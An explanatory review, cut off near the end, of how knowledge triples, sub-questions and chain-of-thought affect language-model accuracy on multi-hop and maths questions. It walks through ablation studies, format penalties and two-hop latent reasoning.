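# Knowledge triples and other structured intermediate steps in language-model reasoning: when decomposition helps and when it only adds context

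## What a structured intermediate step is, and the ways it can raise accuracy

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model processes its context, computes a probability for each possible next token, and adds one token to the end. The context consists of the user's request (the prompt), any passages or examples that come with it, and whatever the model has already written in reply. Anything the model writes before its answer therefore becomes part of the context from which it produces the answer.

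An intermediate step is text that comes between a question and its answer. In chain-of-thought, the best-known form, the steps are ordinary sentences. A structured intermediate step has a fixed format, such as a list of facts each split into subject, relation and object, a set of sub-questions, or conclusions wrapped in tags. Researchers have reported higher accuracy from many such formats, but the reason is often much less clear, because adding structure usually also adds tokens, repeats the evidence, brings in new facts or removes distracting text.

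### One question, answered four ways

For example, an invented passage says that Ana Petri directed the film *The Salt Road*, that she was born in Lund, and that the film's composer was born in Graz. The question is where the film's director was born.

To answer the question, a reader has to combine facts from different sentences of the passage, first finding the film's director and then her birthplace. A question that requires chaining two or more facts like this is called a multi-hop question. The director, Ana Petri, is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two facts, and the question never names her. The composer is a distractor, because the composer's birthplace, Graz, is also connected to the film but is the wrong answer.

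| Way of answering | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | Lund |
| Chain-of-thought | The director of The Salt Road is Ana Petri. Ana Petri was born in Lund. So the answer is Lund. |
| Two triples | (The Salt Road, directed by, Ana Petri), (Ana Petri, born in, Lund). Answer: Lund |
| Two sub-questions | Who directed The Salt Road? Ana Petri. Where was Ana Petri born? Lund. Answer: Lund |

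A knowledge triple is one fact written as subject, relation, object. Many triples together make a knowledge graph, a network with entities as nodes and relations as links. In such a graph, this question is a path of two links from the film to Lund. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) borrowed the triple form from databases of facts in *Boosting Language Models Reasoning with Chain-of-Knowledge Prompting*. Their prompts lead a model to write a list of evidence triples, then an explanation in sentences, then the answer. Extracting triples from a passage is a separate problem. Decomposition means splitting a question into sub-questions whose answers together give the final answer.

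The three longer replies in the table contain the same two facts. If all three raised accuracy equally, the triple format itself would have added nothing over a plain sentence.

### Scores

For short answers the usual score is exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer after light normalisation, which typically ignores capitals, punctuation and articles. If the reference is "Lund", the answer "lund." counts as right but "Lund, Sweden" counts as wrong, even though a human marker would accept it. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. One of the two words in "Lund, Sweden" is in the reference, so precision is 1/2. The reference's only word appears in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 2/3.

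Scores like these also depend on whether the answer is in the expected format. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, therefore scored replies in two ways. Strict scoring accepted a correct answer only in the required box, while content scoring also accepted one outside it. A 125-billion-parameter Qwen model, asked for direct answers to grade-school maths problems, left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 replies. Under strict scoring, a prompt that only got this model to use the box would appear to improve its reasoning enormously.

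Asking a model to reason first can also lower its measured accuracy by disrupting the format of its answer. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning and required replies in JSON, a machine-readable data format. Prompting models to reason first made valid JSON less common in 11 of 13 models, and Mistral-7B's share of valid replies fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. Invalid JSON probably caused some of the drop in those models' accuracy on the hardest level.

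### Six effects of one added step

Suppose a model gets the *Salt Road* question wrong when it answers directly but right when two triples are added to its context. At least six things could explain the difference.

Triples may add new facts. If they had come from an outside source and included (Lund, located in, Sweden), the model could also have named the country where the director was born, which the passage doesn't mention. Triples copied from the passage add no facts. Even when a fact is new, a sentence stating it may well work as well as a triple.

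Knowledge triples may store an intermediate result. To answer a question about a director's birthplace directly, the model has to identify the director and look up her birthplace without writing either step down. Once the name "Ana Petri" is in the context, the model only has to look up her birthplace. Chain-of-thought and sub-questions store the name in the same way.

Writing intermediate steps also gives the model more computation before it answers. Each token requires another pass through the network, so writing twenty tokens before the answer "Lund" adds twenty passes, even if the tokens are only dots. Whether the model benefits from those extra passes is an empirical question.

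A structured step may also raise accuracy by removing irrelevant text. If the two triples replace the passage, Graz is no longer mentioned, and deleting the sentence about the composer would give the same benefit. If the triples are added alongside the passage, the context is longer, still mentions Graz, and contains the useful evidence twice. Both kinds of experiment are called "adding a knowledge graph", which is one reason their results are hard to compare.

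A structured step can also raise accuracy because its format cues the task. A line beginning "(The Salt Road, directed by," signals that the question calls for a chain of relations and that a name comes next. Wang and colleagues suggest that chain-of-thought may work mainly by prescribing an orderly, step-by-step output. They also found no strong connection between the validity of the triples and explanations in their worked examples and the accuracy of the model's predictions. This casts some doubt on the view that such prompts work by teaching the model correct facts. But the finding covers only the examples in the prompt, so it leaves open whether the triples a model writes for a new question have to be true.

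Finally, a structured method often uses extra model calls or samples. Some systems send each sub-question to the model separately, and others generate several complete answers and choose among them. A system that gets five attempts at the birthplace should beat one that gets a single attempt, whatever intermediate steps it writes. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) classifies these methods by shape, starting with a single chain of steps. Self-consistency draws several independent chains from the same prompt and picks the best outcome, usually the most common answer. A tree of thoughts branches at partial solutions and scores the branches, and a graph of thoughts can also merge them.

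### Why a before-and-after comparison cannot separate them

The usual experiment runs a model with the added step and without it, and subtracts:

gain = accuracy with the step − accuracy without it

This yields one number, which may combine up to six effects, some of them negative. The effects need not simply add up, since a stored result may help more once the distractor has been removed. The full method of Wang and colleagues changes several things at once. After the model has written its triples, their program checks each one against a database of facts and computes a reliability score for the whole answer. If the score is too low, the program inserts correct triples into the prompt and runs the model again. The method therefore differs from ordinary chain-of-thought in format, in facts and in the number of calls. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) criticizes the early prompting studies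 on related grounds: they mainly measured overall success, which does not show what part of a reasoning process fails when the input gets longer or noisier.

Separating the effects requires further conditions that each keep one ingredient and drop the others. Wei, Wang and colleagues tested three in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In the first, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. In the second, it wrote only dots, as many as the equation had characters. In the third, it wrote the full reasoning after the answer. GSM8K and MAWPS are sets of maths word problems, and MAWPS includes many easy one-step problems. In the letter task, the model joins the last letters of two names.

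| What the model writes (accuracy, %) | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 |

The last row is the most informative because the worked examples contain the same reasoning and facts at about the same length, but in a different order, and the gain disappears. The reasoning therefore helped LaMDA only when it came before the answer. The dots are evidence against extra computation as the explanation, but weaker evidence than they seem, because a row of dots as long as an equation is shorter than a paragraph of reasoning, so the two conditions did not use equal computation.

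The equation is the closest thing to a triple here because it is a compact formal statement rather than sentences. It produced a little under half of the gain on MAWPS and none on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think the harder questions are too difficult to translate directly into symbols. In their example, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping-pong and 25% more in the next 20, and LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. The 20 is minutes where it should be points, which supports their explanation. But the expression happens to equal 9, the right answer, so the model also got the arithmetic wrong, and a condition built to isolate one effect mixed two kinds of failure.

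### A short history, 2021 to 2026

Models wrote out intermediate steps before the term "chain of thought" was in use. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, mentions the earlier "scratchpads" of Maxwell Nye and colleagues, on which models wrote intermediate computations, mostly for computer programs. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that a prompt could produce such steps without further training. With eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning between question and answer, Google's PaLM 540B solved 56.9% of GSM8K problems, up from 17.9%. Models well below 100 billion parameters mostly gained nothing, and many of the smallest got worse. Later that year Takeshi Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce the same behaviour, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts.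 According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model size needed for this has been falling since, partly because developers now train models on chains of thought.

Self-consistency, trees, graphs and the triples of Chain-of-Knowledge followed within about two years. The first broad audit, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025), pooled results from more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets. It found large gains from chain-of-thought mainly in maths and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy was almost identical with and without chain-of-thought unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign, which a question about a film director's birthplace does not.

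Meanwhile, developers had begun to train what are now called reasoning models, which write a long chain-of-thought before answering, without being asked. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a reading list with dated entries on the writer Gwern's website, shows how quickly this happened, with evaluations of OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI announced GPT-5 as having "thinking built in". OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, describes "reasoning tokens" that a model uses to break down a prompt and consider several approaches, in addition to the tokens in the prompt and reply. In 2026, some of the strongest models no longer let users turn thinking off. According to Anthropic's documentation, any request to disable it in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error.

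### Why reasoning models change the baseline

Comparing accuracy with and without triples is less informative for reasoning models, because they may write intermediate steps in both conditions. If a model writes "the director is Ana Petri" on its own, adding two triples only replaces one written chain with another. The measured gain may then be near zero even though the model's accuracy depends entirely on having the name written down.

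Switching off a model's reasoning mode, where that is possible, does not necessarily stop it from writing out its reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found visible reasoning in 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's replies to open-ended questions when its thinking mode was disabled. Under strict instructions to give only the answer, five models complied on such questions about 40% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points.

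Ariel and colleagues measured how this affects reported gains by comparing two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, the prompt asks for the answer alone. For a forced answer, the experimenter writes the opening of the answer into the reply and stops the model a few words later. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in the baseline. On competition maths, chain-of-thought raised the score of their most accurate model, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. Neither figure is an exact measure of the gain, because a requested answer can still include reasoning, and forcing an answer can disturb it in ways other than removing written reasoning.

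In one of their side results, placing five answer-only examples before the real question lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.67 points on the requested measure but raised it by 2.87 points on the forced measure. The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning unprompted, cutting the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. A prompt full of triples could plausibly do the same, and a study would then wrongly attribute the loss in accuracy to the triples themselves rather than to the suppression of free reasoning.

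Multi-hop questions may also leave little room for improvement. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, chain-of-thought added a median of 0.7 points across the 29 smaller models that Ariel and colleagues tested with the passages in the prompt. The strongest models can follow long chains without writing out any steps. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by instructing it to give its answer as the first token, and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. The model scored 97% on GSM1k, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 100% on chains of up to ten look-ups. The *Salt Road* question requires two look-ups, so a model like that should answer "Lund" with or without the triples. Measuring how much the triples help therefore requires either a much harder question or a weaker model, whose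 results may not apply to stronger models.

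## Extracting triples and writing them into a prompt

A person wrote the two triples in the *Salt Road* example. In a working system, a language model has to extract triples itself, usually over several prompts, and it can omit or invent a fact at each one. A poor score for triples may therefore come mostly from bad extraction rather than the format.

### From a passage to a list of triples

In the most common pipeline, the model first lists the entities in the passage: *The Salt Road*, Ana Petri, Lund, the composer and Graz. It then extracts relations and writes each one as a triple, such as (Ana Petri, born in, Lund). A filter removes duplicate, malformed and irrelevant triples, and some systems also check the triples against the passage or a database. A program writes the remaining triples one after another as plain text (linearised triples) and puts them into a prompt with the question.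 The model then answers from the triples, with or without the passage. In the methods below, the language model reads the triples itself, though a rule engine could follow the links between them instead.

Fixing the list of entities first loses facts about anything missing from the list. In *SocraticKG*, Choi, Jeon and colleagues (2026) turned 100 articles into knowledge graphs and looked for 15 known facts from each article. A program retrieved the part of the graph nearest to each fact, and GPT-4o judged whether that part supported the fact. Extracting triples directly, without listing entities first, kept 66.5% of the facts with a small Qwen model and 86.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet. KGGen, which lists entities first, kept fewer with every model they tried, between 44.3% and 69.1%. The graphs may contain somewhat more facts than these figures suggest, because a fact in the graph still counts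 as lost if it is outside the part the program retrieved.

Losing a link between facts does the most damage when a question takes several connected facts to answer. One article describes how bees help plants to cross-pollinate, which increases genetic diversity. Direct extraction and KGGen broke up or oversimplified this chain, losing the bridge entity that a two-step question would need. Choi and colleagues got better results by having the model first write questions and answers about the article (who, what, when, where, why and how), with names in place of pronouns, and then extract triples from each pair. This kept between 73.4% and 96.3% of the facts. It also made the graphs much bigger. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the 100 articles produced 14,849 triples instead of 4,417.

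### What a triple leaves out

Even a perfect extractor has to fit each fact into three slots. Suppose the passage about Ana Petri continues:

*In 2019 Ana Petri agreed to sell The Salt Road to Norlight for two million euros, but not if the studio cut the ending.*

A simple extractor might produce (Ana Petri, sold, The Salt Road), (The Salt Road, sold to, Norlight) and (The Salt Road, price, two million euros). These triples omit the year and the condition, including its "not", so an agreement that might fall through becomes a completed sale. They also split one deal into three separate facts. If Petri later sold the film to someone else, nothing would show which buyer had paid the two million. Someone who read only the triples would conclude that Norlight owns the film, while a careful reader of the original sentence would see that this depends on the condition.

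The standard repair is to make the deal itself an entity:

(deal 1, seller, Ana Petri), (deal 1, film, The Salt Road), (deal 1, buyer, Norlight), (deal 1, price, two million euros), (deal 1, year agreed, 2019), (deal 1, void if, Norlight cuts the ending)

This keeps everything, but it uses 34 words where the sentence used 24, and the last triple works only because its third slot holds a whole clause of ordinary English. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their graphs, where triples with two participants may oversimplify details of time and place, which relations with more participants could hold more compactly.

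### Passage, question or memory

Researchers use the word "extraction" for triples from quite different places, and what the triples can add depends on where they come from.

| Source of the triples | Triples for the director's birthplace | What they can add |
|---|---|---|
| The passage | (The Salt Road, directed by, Ana Petri), (Ana Petri, born in, Lund) | A selection of the evidence, but no outside facts |
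| The question | (The Salt Road, directed by, #1), (#1, born in, #2) | A plan, with variables for the unknowns |
| The model's memory | The same two triples as from the passage, if the model knows the film | Facts that the model recalls, which may be false |

Reasoning with Graphs takes its triples from the passage, as do Ruosen Li and Xinya Du's semantic graphs. Graph Elicitation and Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought start from the question. Chain-of-Knowledge, the oldest method covered here, relies on the model's memory.

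### Chain-of-Knowledge: triples from memory

Wang and colleagues designed Chain-of-Knowledge to address false statements in a model's reasoning. In one example they found, a model using chain-of-thought was asked whether the sentence "Derrick White backhanded a shot" was plausible. It reasoned that White, who plays basketball, was most likely a hockey player, and it answered incorrectly. A false statement like that is easy to miss in a paragraph, but a program can look it up if it is written as a triple.

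To build the prompt, they sampled questions and prompted the model with "Let's think step by step" to write an explanation for each one. They then retrieved related triples from databases, and five annotators used these to write the evidence triples for each example by hand. Given these examples, the model answers a new question by writing evidence triples, then an explanation (the "explanation hints"), then the answer.

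The verification step gives each response a reliability score:

reliability = γ × (average factuality of the triples) + (1 − γ) × faithfulness

The weight γ is 0.5 by default. For factuality, the program looks for each triple in the database. If the triple isn't there, a model trained on the database estimates its plausibility by adding the relation's vector to the subject's and measuring the distance from the result to the object's vector. The printed formula adds this distance directly to the score, which would reward implausible triples, so the working program presumably inverts it. For faithfulness, another model measures how similar the explanation is to the question, triples and answer combined. If the score falls below a threshold, the program corrects the low-scoring triples and reruns the language model. If no attempt passes, it keeps the answer with the highest score.

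Both halves of the score have weaknesses. If one of two triples scores 1, the other scores 0 and the similarity is 0.8, the total is 0.65, which would pass a threshold of 0.5 despite the false triple. Faithfulness usually means how well written reasoning reflects what determined the answer, but similarity between two texts by the same model shows only that they agree. A wrong answer with a matching wrong explanation can therefore score well.

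Wang and colleagues tested the method on six sets of commonsense and factual questions, two symbolic tasks and four sets of maths problems. The main models were OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long since superseded. These are some of the GPT-3.5 Turbo results, where "ten samples" means self-consistency with ten reasoning chains:

| Method (accuracy, %) | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | BoolQ | Last letters | GSM8K |
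|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 76.5 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Chain-of-thought, ten samples | 78.2 | 63.7 | 66.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 |
| Chain-of-Knowledge | 77.1 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 83.2 |
| Chain-of-Knowledge with verification | 77.8 | 64.5 | 69.2 | 65.4 | not tested |

On the six commonsense and factual datasets, the triple prompt alone beat chain-of-thought by 0.6 to 2.8 points, and verification added another 0.7 to 1.5. Both gains are small, and on CommonsenseQA, ordinary chain-of-thought with ten samples did slightly better than triples with verification. On the last-letters task, triples lowered accuracy by almost 10 points. Verification recovered only about 2 points, even though its database for this task contained triples such as (system, last letter, m), which are the intermediate results the model needs.

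With the older model, text-davinci-002, Chain-of-Knowledge scored 75.4% on CommonsenseQA and 73.9% on OpenBookQA, lower than the 79.5% and 76.6% from prompts whose examples contained no reasoning. On these two datasets, the triples recovered part of the accuracy lost by asking for reasoning.

The most informative ablation (a test that removes one component) removed either the evidence triples or the explanations. Removing the triples hurt performance more on all four tasks tested, and Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that explicit triples are the most important part of the method. But accuracy fell only slightly when random triples replaced all those in the worked examples. These results could both be explained if the examples mainly teach the model to list facts before answering. However, removing the triples also shortens the reply, and no condition replaced them with sentences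 of equal length, so the shorter reply may account for some of the drop.

The advantage also shrank with better models. On CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, the average improvement over chain-of-thought, with and without sampling, was 1.6 points for text-davinci-002, 1.4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.0 for GPT-4.

### Triples with gaps: Graph Elicitation

Triples taken from the question can show what to look up, though they can't contain the answer. *Graph Elicitation for Guiding Multi-Step Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Park, Patel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the director of film The Golden Calf (1930 Film)?" The model turns this into (The Golden Calf; director; name: #1) and (name: #1; spouse; name: #2), where "name" indicates what type of thing is missing.

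The program picks a triple with a single unknown, and the model turns it into a sub-question, such as "Who directed The Golden Calf?" If the model is confident in its answer, Millard Webb, the program writes that name wherever #1 appears. The second triple then has only one unknown, so the model can turn it into the next sub-question. If the model's confidence is low, the program searches for paragraphs using the sub-question as its query. The model extracts triples from those paragraphs, discards the irrelevant ones and answers from the rest. The cycle stops when no unknowns remain or after ten rounds.

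The full method beat every baseline that Park and colleagues tried. But it changes how the question is split, what the program searches for and how the evidence looks, all at once. Their best ablation separates the first two. It used Llama-3 8B, a small model from 2024, on 500 questions from each of two multi-hop sets:

| Search query | How the model gets its sub-questions | 2WikiMultihopQA (exact match, %) | MuSiQue (exact match, %) |
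|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question | No sub-questions | 35.0 | 16.2 |
| Whole question | From examples | 35.8 | 16.4 |
| Whole question | From triples | 37.6 | 17.0 |
| Sub-question | From examples | 49.2 | 22.4 |
| Sub-question | From triples | 53.0 | 23.8 |

Most of the improvement came from better searches. Splitting the question into sub-questions raised exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA by only 0.8 points while the program still searched with the whole question. Searching with the sub-questions added another 13.4 points. The triples added 3.8 more, or 19 questions out of 500, but only 1.4 on MuSiQue. They seem to help by keeping the sub-questions on topic. Without them, when comparing two films, the model generated a sub-question about who had directed a third film that was not in the question, and then gave that film as its answer.

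Changing the evidence had a smaller effect. Replacing the retrieved paragraphs with the relevant triples from them raised exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA from 52.0% to 53.4%, a gain of seven questions. Then discarding sub-questions with low-confidence answers lowered it to 53.0%.

*Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (Su, Le and colleagues, 2023) also turns the question into triples with numbered gaps, but the triples can contain free text, as in (flag of the #1, applies to jurisdiction, #2). A program fills the gaps from the Wikidata knowledge graph, from retrieved text and, as a last resort, from the model's memory. With Llama 2 70B, answering directly gave an exact match of 33% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 14% on MuSiQue. Filling the gaps from memory alone raised these scores to 46% and 24%, though this method also sampled several chains and took a vote, while direct answering did not.

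Adding the knowledge graph to memory then raised the score on 2WikiMultihopQA to 81%, but on MuSiQue only to 28%. This is probably because 2WikiMultihopQA was built using Wikidata, so the graph contains many of the facts its questions ask for. Retrieved text helped far more on MuSiQue, raising the score from 24% to 39%. The jump to 81% therefore owes more to which facts were available than to the triple format.

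Su and colleagues also examined errors by hand. In their sample of 37 errors from 2WikiMultihopQA, bad triples caused only 3%, and most of the answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently. On MuSiQue, whose questions are less regular, bad triples caused 26% of 50 errors, and failures to find the right fact caused 52%.

### Reasoning with Graphs: finding what the passage implies

*Reasoning with Graphs* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2025) has the model build a graph from the passage and check it before answering. The model writes a first list of triples, then is prompted to check whether the graph meets all the requirements in the text. If it doesn't, the model adds or corrects triples, for up to five rounds. The model then answers using both the graph and the original text.

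The method suits puzzles that require inferring unstated facts. In one puzzle, Alice has three sisters, and her father's brother has one son and five nephews and nieces. Alice and her sisters account for only four of the five, so Alice must have another, unmentioned cousin. On a set of such puzzles, GPT-4o scored 12% with a plain prompt, 24% with chain-of-thought and 53% with Reasoning with Graphs.

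Han and colleagues then added the missing relatives to the puzzles in ordinary sentences. GPT-4o now scored 88% with the plain prompt, 94% with chain-of-thought and 100% with the graph. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the missing facts, and once the model had them, sentences worked almost as well as triples. GPT-4o's scores are all multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that there were only 17 puzzles and that, with the relatives added, the graph beat chain-of-thought by one puzzle.

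This leaves open why the model found the missing relatives more often while building a graph. Drawing up triples may expose gaps, but so may being told several times to check the work. None of the baselines had the model repeatedly check a list of relatives written in sentences. The checking also wasn't very reliable. In the published solution to the Alice puzzle, GPT-4o makes the missing cousin a child of the father's brother, but a man's own child can't be his nephew or niece. The graph still passed verification, and the final count of five cousins happened to be right.

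On multi-hop questions, where the passages do contain the facts, GPT-4o's score rose from 61% to 72% on MuSiQue and from 72% to 77% on HotpotQA. Chain-of-thought prompting barely changed either score. Han and colleagues suggest that the graph cuts out irrelevant information and shortens the path to the answer. Only the second explanation fits their set-up easily, because the answering prompt still includes the passages, including the distractors.

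One of their examples also shows a model working around the limits of a triple. For a question about when a certain country abolished the death penalty, GPT-4o wrote triples such as (Capital Punishment, abolished in, Great Britain). The triple had no slot for the year, so GPT-4o put 1965 after the closing bracket.

None of the models in these four sets of experiments was a reasoning model. They ranged from text-davinci-002 to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. A reasoning model may well work out the missing cousin in its own chain-of-thought, so the gains may be smaller.

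### Triples or sentences

*Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (Dai, Hua and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT answered more questions correctly when the prompt gave facts as triples than when it gave the same facts as sentences. On LC-QuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikidata, ChatGPT answered 16.4% correctly with no added facts and 50.8% with the necessary triples in random order. Accuracy was only 23.3% when a set of rules turned the same triples into sentences, and 21.1% when a language model wrote the sentences.

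Such a large difference could mean that the conversion garbled the facts. Dai and colleagues therefore also ran the comparison on 800 human-written Wikipedia documents from DocRED, a dataset in which annotators have marked the triples. They gave the models either the document or its triples. GPT-4o scored 29.2% with the document and 73.4% with the triples on questions that need one fact, and 14.8% and 19.5% on questions that need two.

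This comparison favours triples in two ways. Dai and colleagues generated the questions from the triples, so the questions were likely to match the triples' wording more closely than the document's. The triples also leave out the document's distracting text. It would be surprising if GPT-4o really missed a single stated fact in a short article more than two-thirds of the time, so the match between questions and triples probably accounts for much of the difference. The results do show that models can use a shuffled list of triples well without it being turned into fluent prose.

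*Thinking with Knowledge Graphs* (Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis, 2024) compared sentences, JSON and Python code as ways of writing two-step facts for Llama 3.1 models. Python gave the best results, but the Python code also shows how to look up one fact and use the result to look up the next, which may explain its advantage. The JSON version only stores the facts. The best format also differed between models. When Dai and colleagues supplied the 100 most relevant triples for each question, ChatGPT did best with a relevance score beside each triple, while the Vicuna models did best with a ranked list without scores.

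### How much noise a model tolerates

Dai and colleagues also tested the effect of damaging the triples, starting from a large set around each LC-QuAD question. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 50.6% to 40.8% when they deleted half the nodes at random, and to 40.3% when they replaced half with unrelated ones. With 90% deleted, accuracy was 19.2%, slightly above the 16.4% with no triples.

Triples helped even without the facts that lead to the answer. When Dai and colleagues removed every path from the question to the answer but kept the neighbouring triples, ChatGPT scored 27.5%, 11 points higher than with no triples. They suggest that related triples prompt the model to recall facts it learned in training. The neighbouring triples might also narrow down the possible answers, for instance by showing that a person is a film director. Either way, simply comparing scores with and without triples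 can mislead, because some of what looks like reasoning over a graph may be a response to any text on the right subject.

### Does a strict output format lower accuracy?

When a model has to write its own reasoning in a fixed format, rather than just read triples, the format may make the reasoning worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats can lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, although they can help with classification, perhaps by restricting the model to valid choices. Letting the model answer in ordinary language and converting the answer afterwards barely reduced accuracy.

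Kurt quickly disputed the evaluations behind this claim in *Say What You Mean*, a post on the blog of .txt, a company that works on structured generation and so has an interest in the outcome. A general problem with such comparisons is that a prompt asking for JSON is usually longer and more detailed than one asking for a plain answer. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reports that a 2026 analysis by Yuan and colleagues tried to isolate the causal effect of format and found none in 43 of 48 scenarios.

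In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of instructing a model to use a format from the effect of constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the format. They tested six models with downloadable weights on maths, science and logic questions, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of the 144 combinations of model, task, format and decoding, and rose significantly in 4. Most of the harm came from the instruction. When they compared the same prompt with and without blocking, 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a significant effect already showed it without blocking.

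Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average from format instructions alone. For the other models, Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason first, either in a separate reply or in an extended thinking mode. This is the most relevant result here for reasoning models, which reason before writing the formatted output.

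Fan added a useful control: a prompt that asks for the same analysis as the JSON prompt, in about as much detail, but lets the model reply in prose. These are the results on 100 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition questions:

| Model (accuracy, %) | Chain-of-thought | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
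| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The detailed instructions lowered the two weaker models' scores by 8 to 9 points, and requiring JSON lowered them by another 19 to 28. Fan explains the losses by arguing that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, so only a model with spare capacity can do both. But Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate without JSON, so those scores couldn't be used to tell which one had spare capacity. Until someone can measure spare capacity independently, it will be hard to use the theory to predict which models will lose accuracy.

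Haiku's result also seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for the same model. Most of Haiku's 36-point drop came from replies that hit the token limit before reaching an answer. Fan's JSON format required the model to restate the problem, list the known values and verify each step, which used many tokens. GPT-4o-mini is stronger evidence of a real penalty, because it still lost 28 points with four times the token limit and no replies cut short.

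As in the other studies, reasoning first and formatting later helped. In a separate run, it raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for free reasoning. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) builds this order into the decoder, which lets the model reason freely until it writes a trigger token and then starts enforcing the format.

These experiments mostly concern formats such as JSON and XML, and a short list of triples demands much less of a model than Fan's JSON. Still, they point to a tradeoff for triple prompts. Chain-of-Knowledge has the model write triples first, so they can influence the answer, but a weaker model may have trouble reasoning and formatting at the same time. That risk is smaller if the model reasons in sentences first, but then the director's name is already in its context by the time it writes (The Salt Road, directed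 by, Ana Petri). The triple therefore adds little to the answer, although a program can still use it to check the reasoning.

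## Answering in steps: what a written intermediate result adds

In the *Salt Road* example, the most useful part of the triples is probably the name they share, "Ana Petri". A sentence or a sub-question may supply that name just as well. How much the written name helps depends on whether the model could have made both look-ups without it.

### Why a model may need the name in writing

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks of stacked layers. To produce a token, a transformer runs the text through its layers once, from bottom to top. At each layer, a position in the text can use information from earlier positions, but only what the layer below has computed there. A model with 80 layers therefore performs about 80 rounds of computation in sequence before it produces a token. A longer prompt increases the computation each layer does in parallel, but it doesn't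 add layers.

To answer "Lund" without writing any intermediate step, the model has to retrieve the director in a lower layer and her birthplace in a higher one. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that this can fail because of where the model stores its facts. Suppose it stores the film's director in layer 20 and Petri's birthplace in layer 10. By the time it has retrieved her name, layer 10 has already run. If the model writes the name, the name becomes part of the input and passes through every layer, including layer 10.

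If storage order were the only obstacle, two-hop answers should be right about half the time. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and higher layers on the second. Without written steps, the model still performed at about chance level. They suspect the problem is that a model learns to produce a name as output when it learns who directed a film, but learns to use a name as input when it learns where someone was born. Within a single pass, the internal form that produces "Ana Petri" may not work as a key for the next look-up, but writing the name lets the model use it as input.

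In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch of this kind in a small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact individually, but two-hop questions about only some of them. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact came from the group used in two-hop training questions, but accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact had appeared only on its own.

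In both cases, the lower layers formed a usable representation of the bridge entity by about layer 5. But for single facts, the answer was already available by that layer, so the upper layers had mostly learned to convert a finished answer into an output and had not learned to look up anything further. Zhang and colleagues largely fixed this by sharing parameters between the lower and upper layers and running the network's result through them a second time, which serves roughly the same purpose as writing out the bridge entity's name.

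### What the theory of serial computation proves

A more general argument for writing intermediate results concerns problems that need more sequential steps as the input gets longer. For example, a prompt might list n shuffles of five cups and ask for the final order. A transformer that answers immediately has to combine all n shuffles in a fixed number of layers. If it writes down the order after each shuffle, it only has to apply the next shuffle to the last order it wrote.

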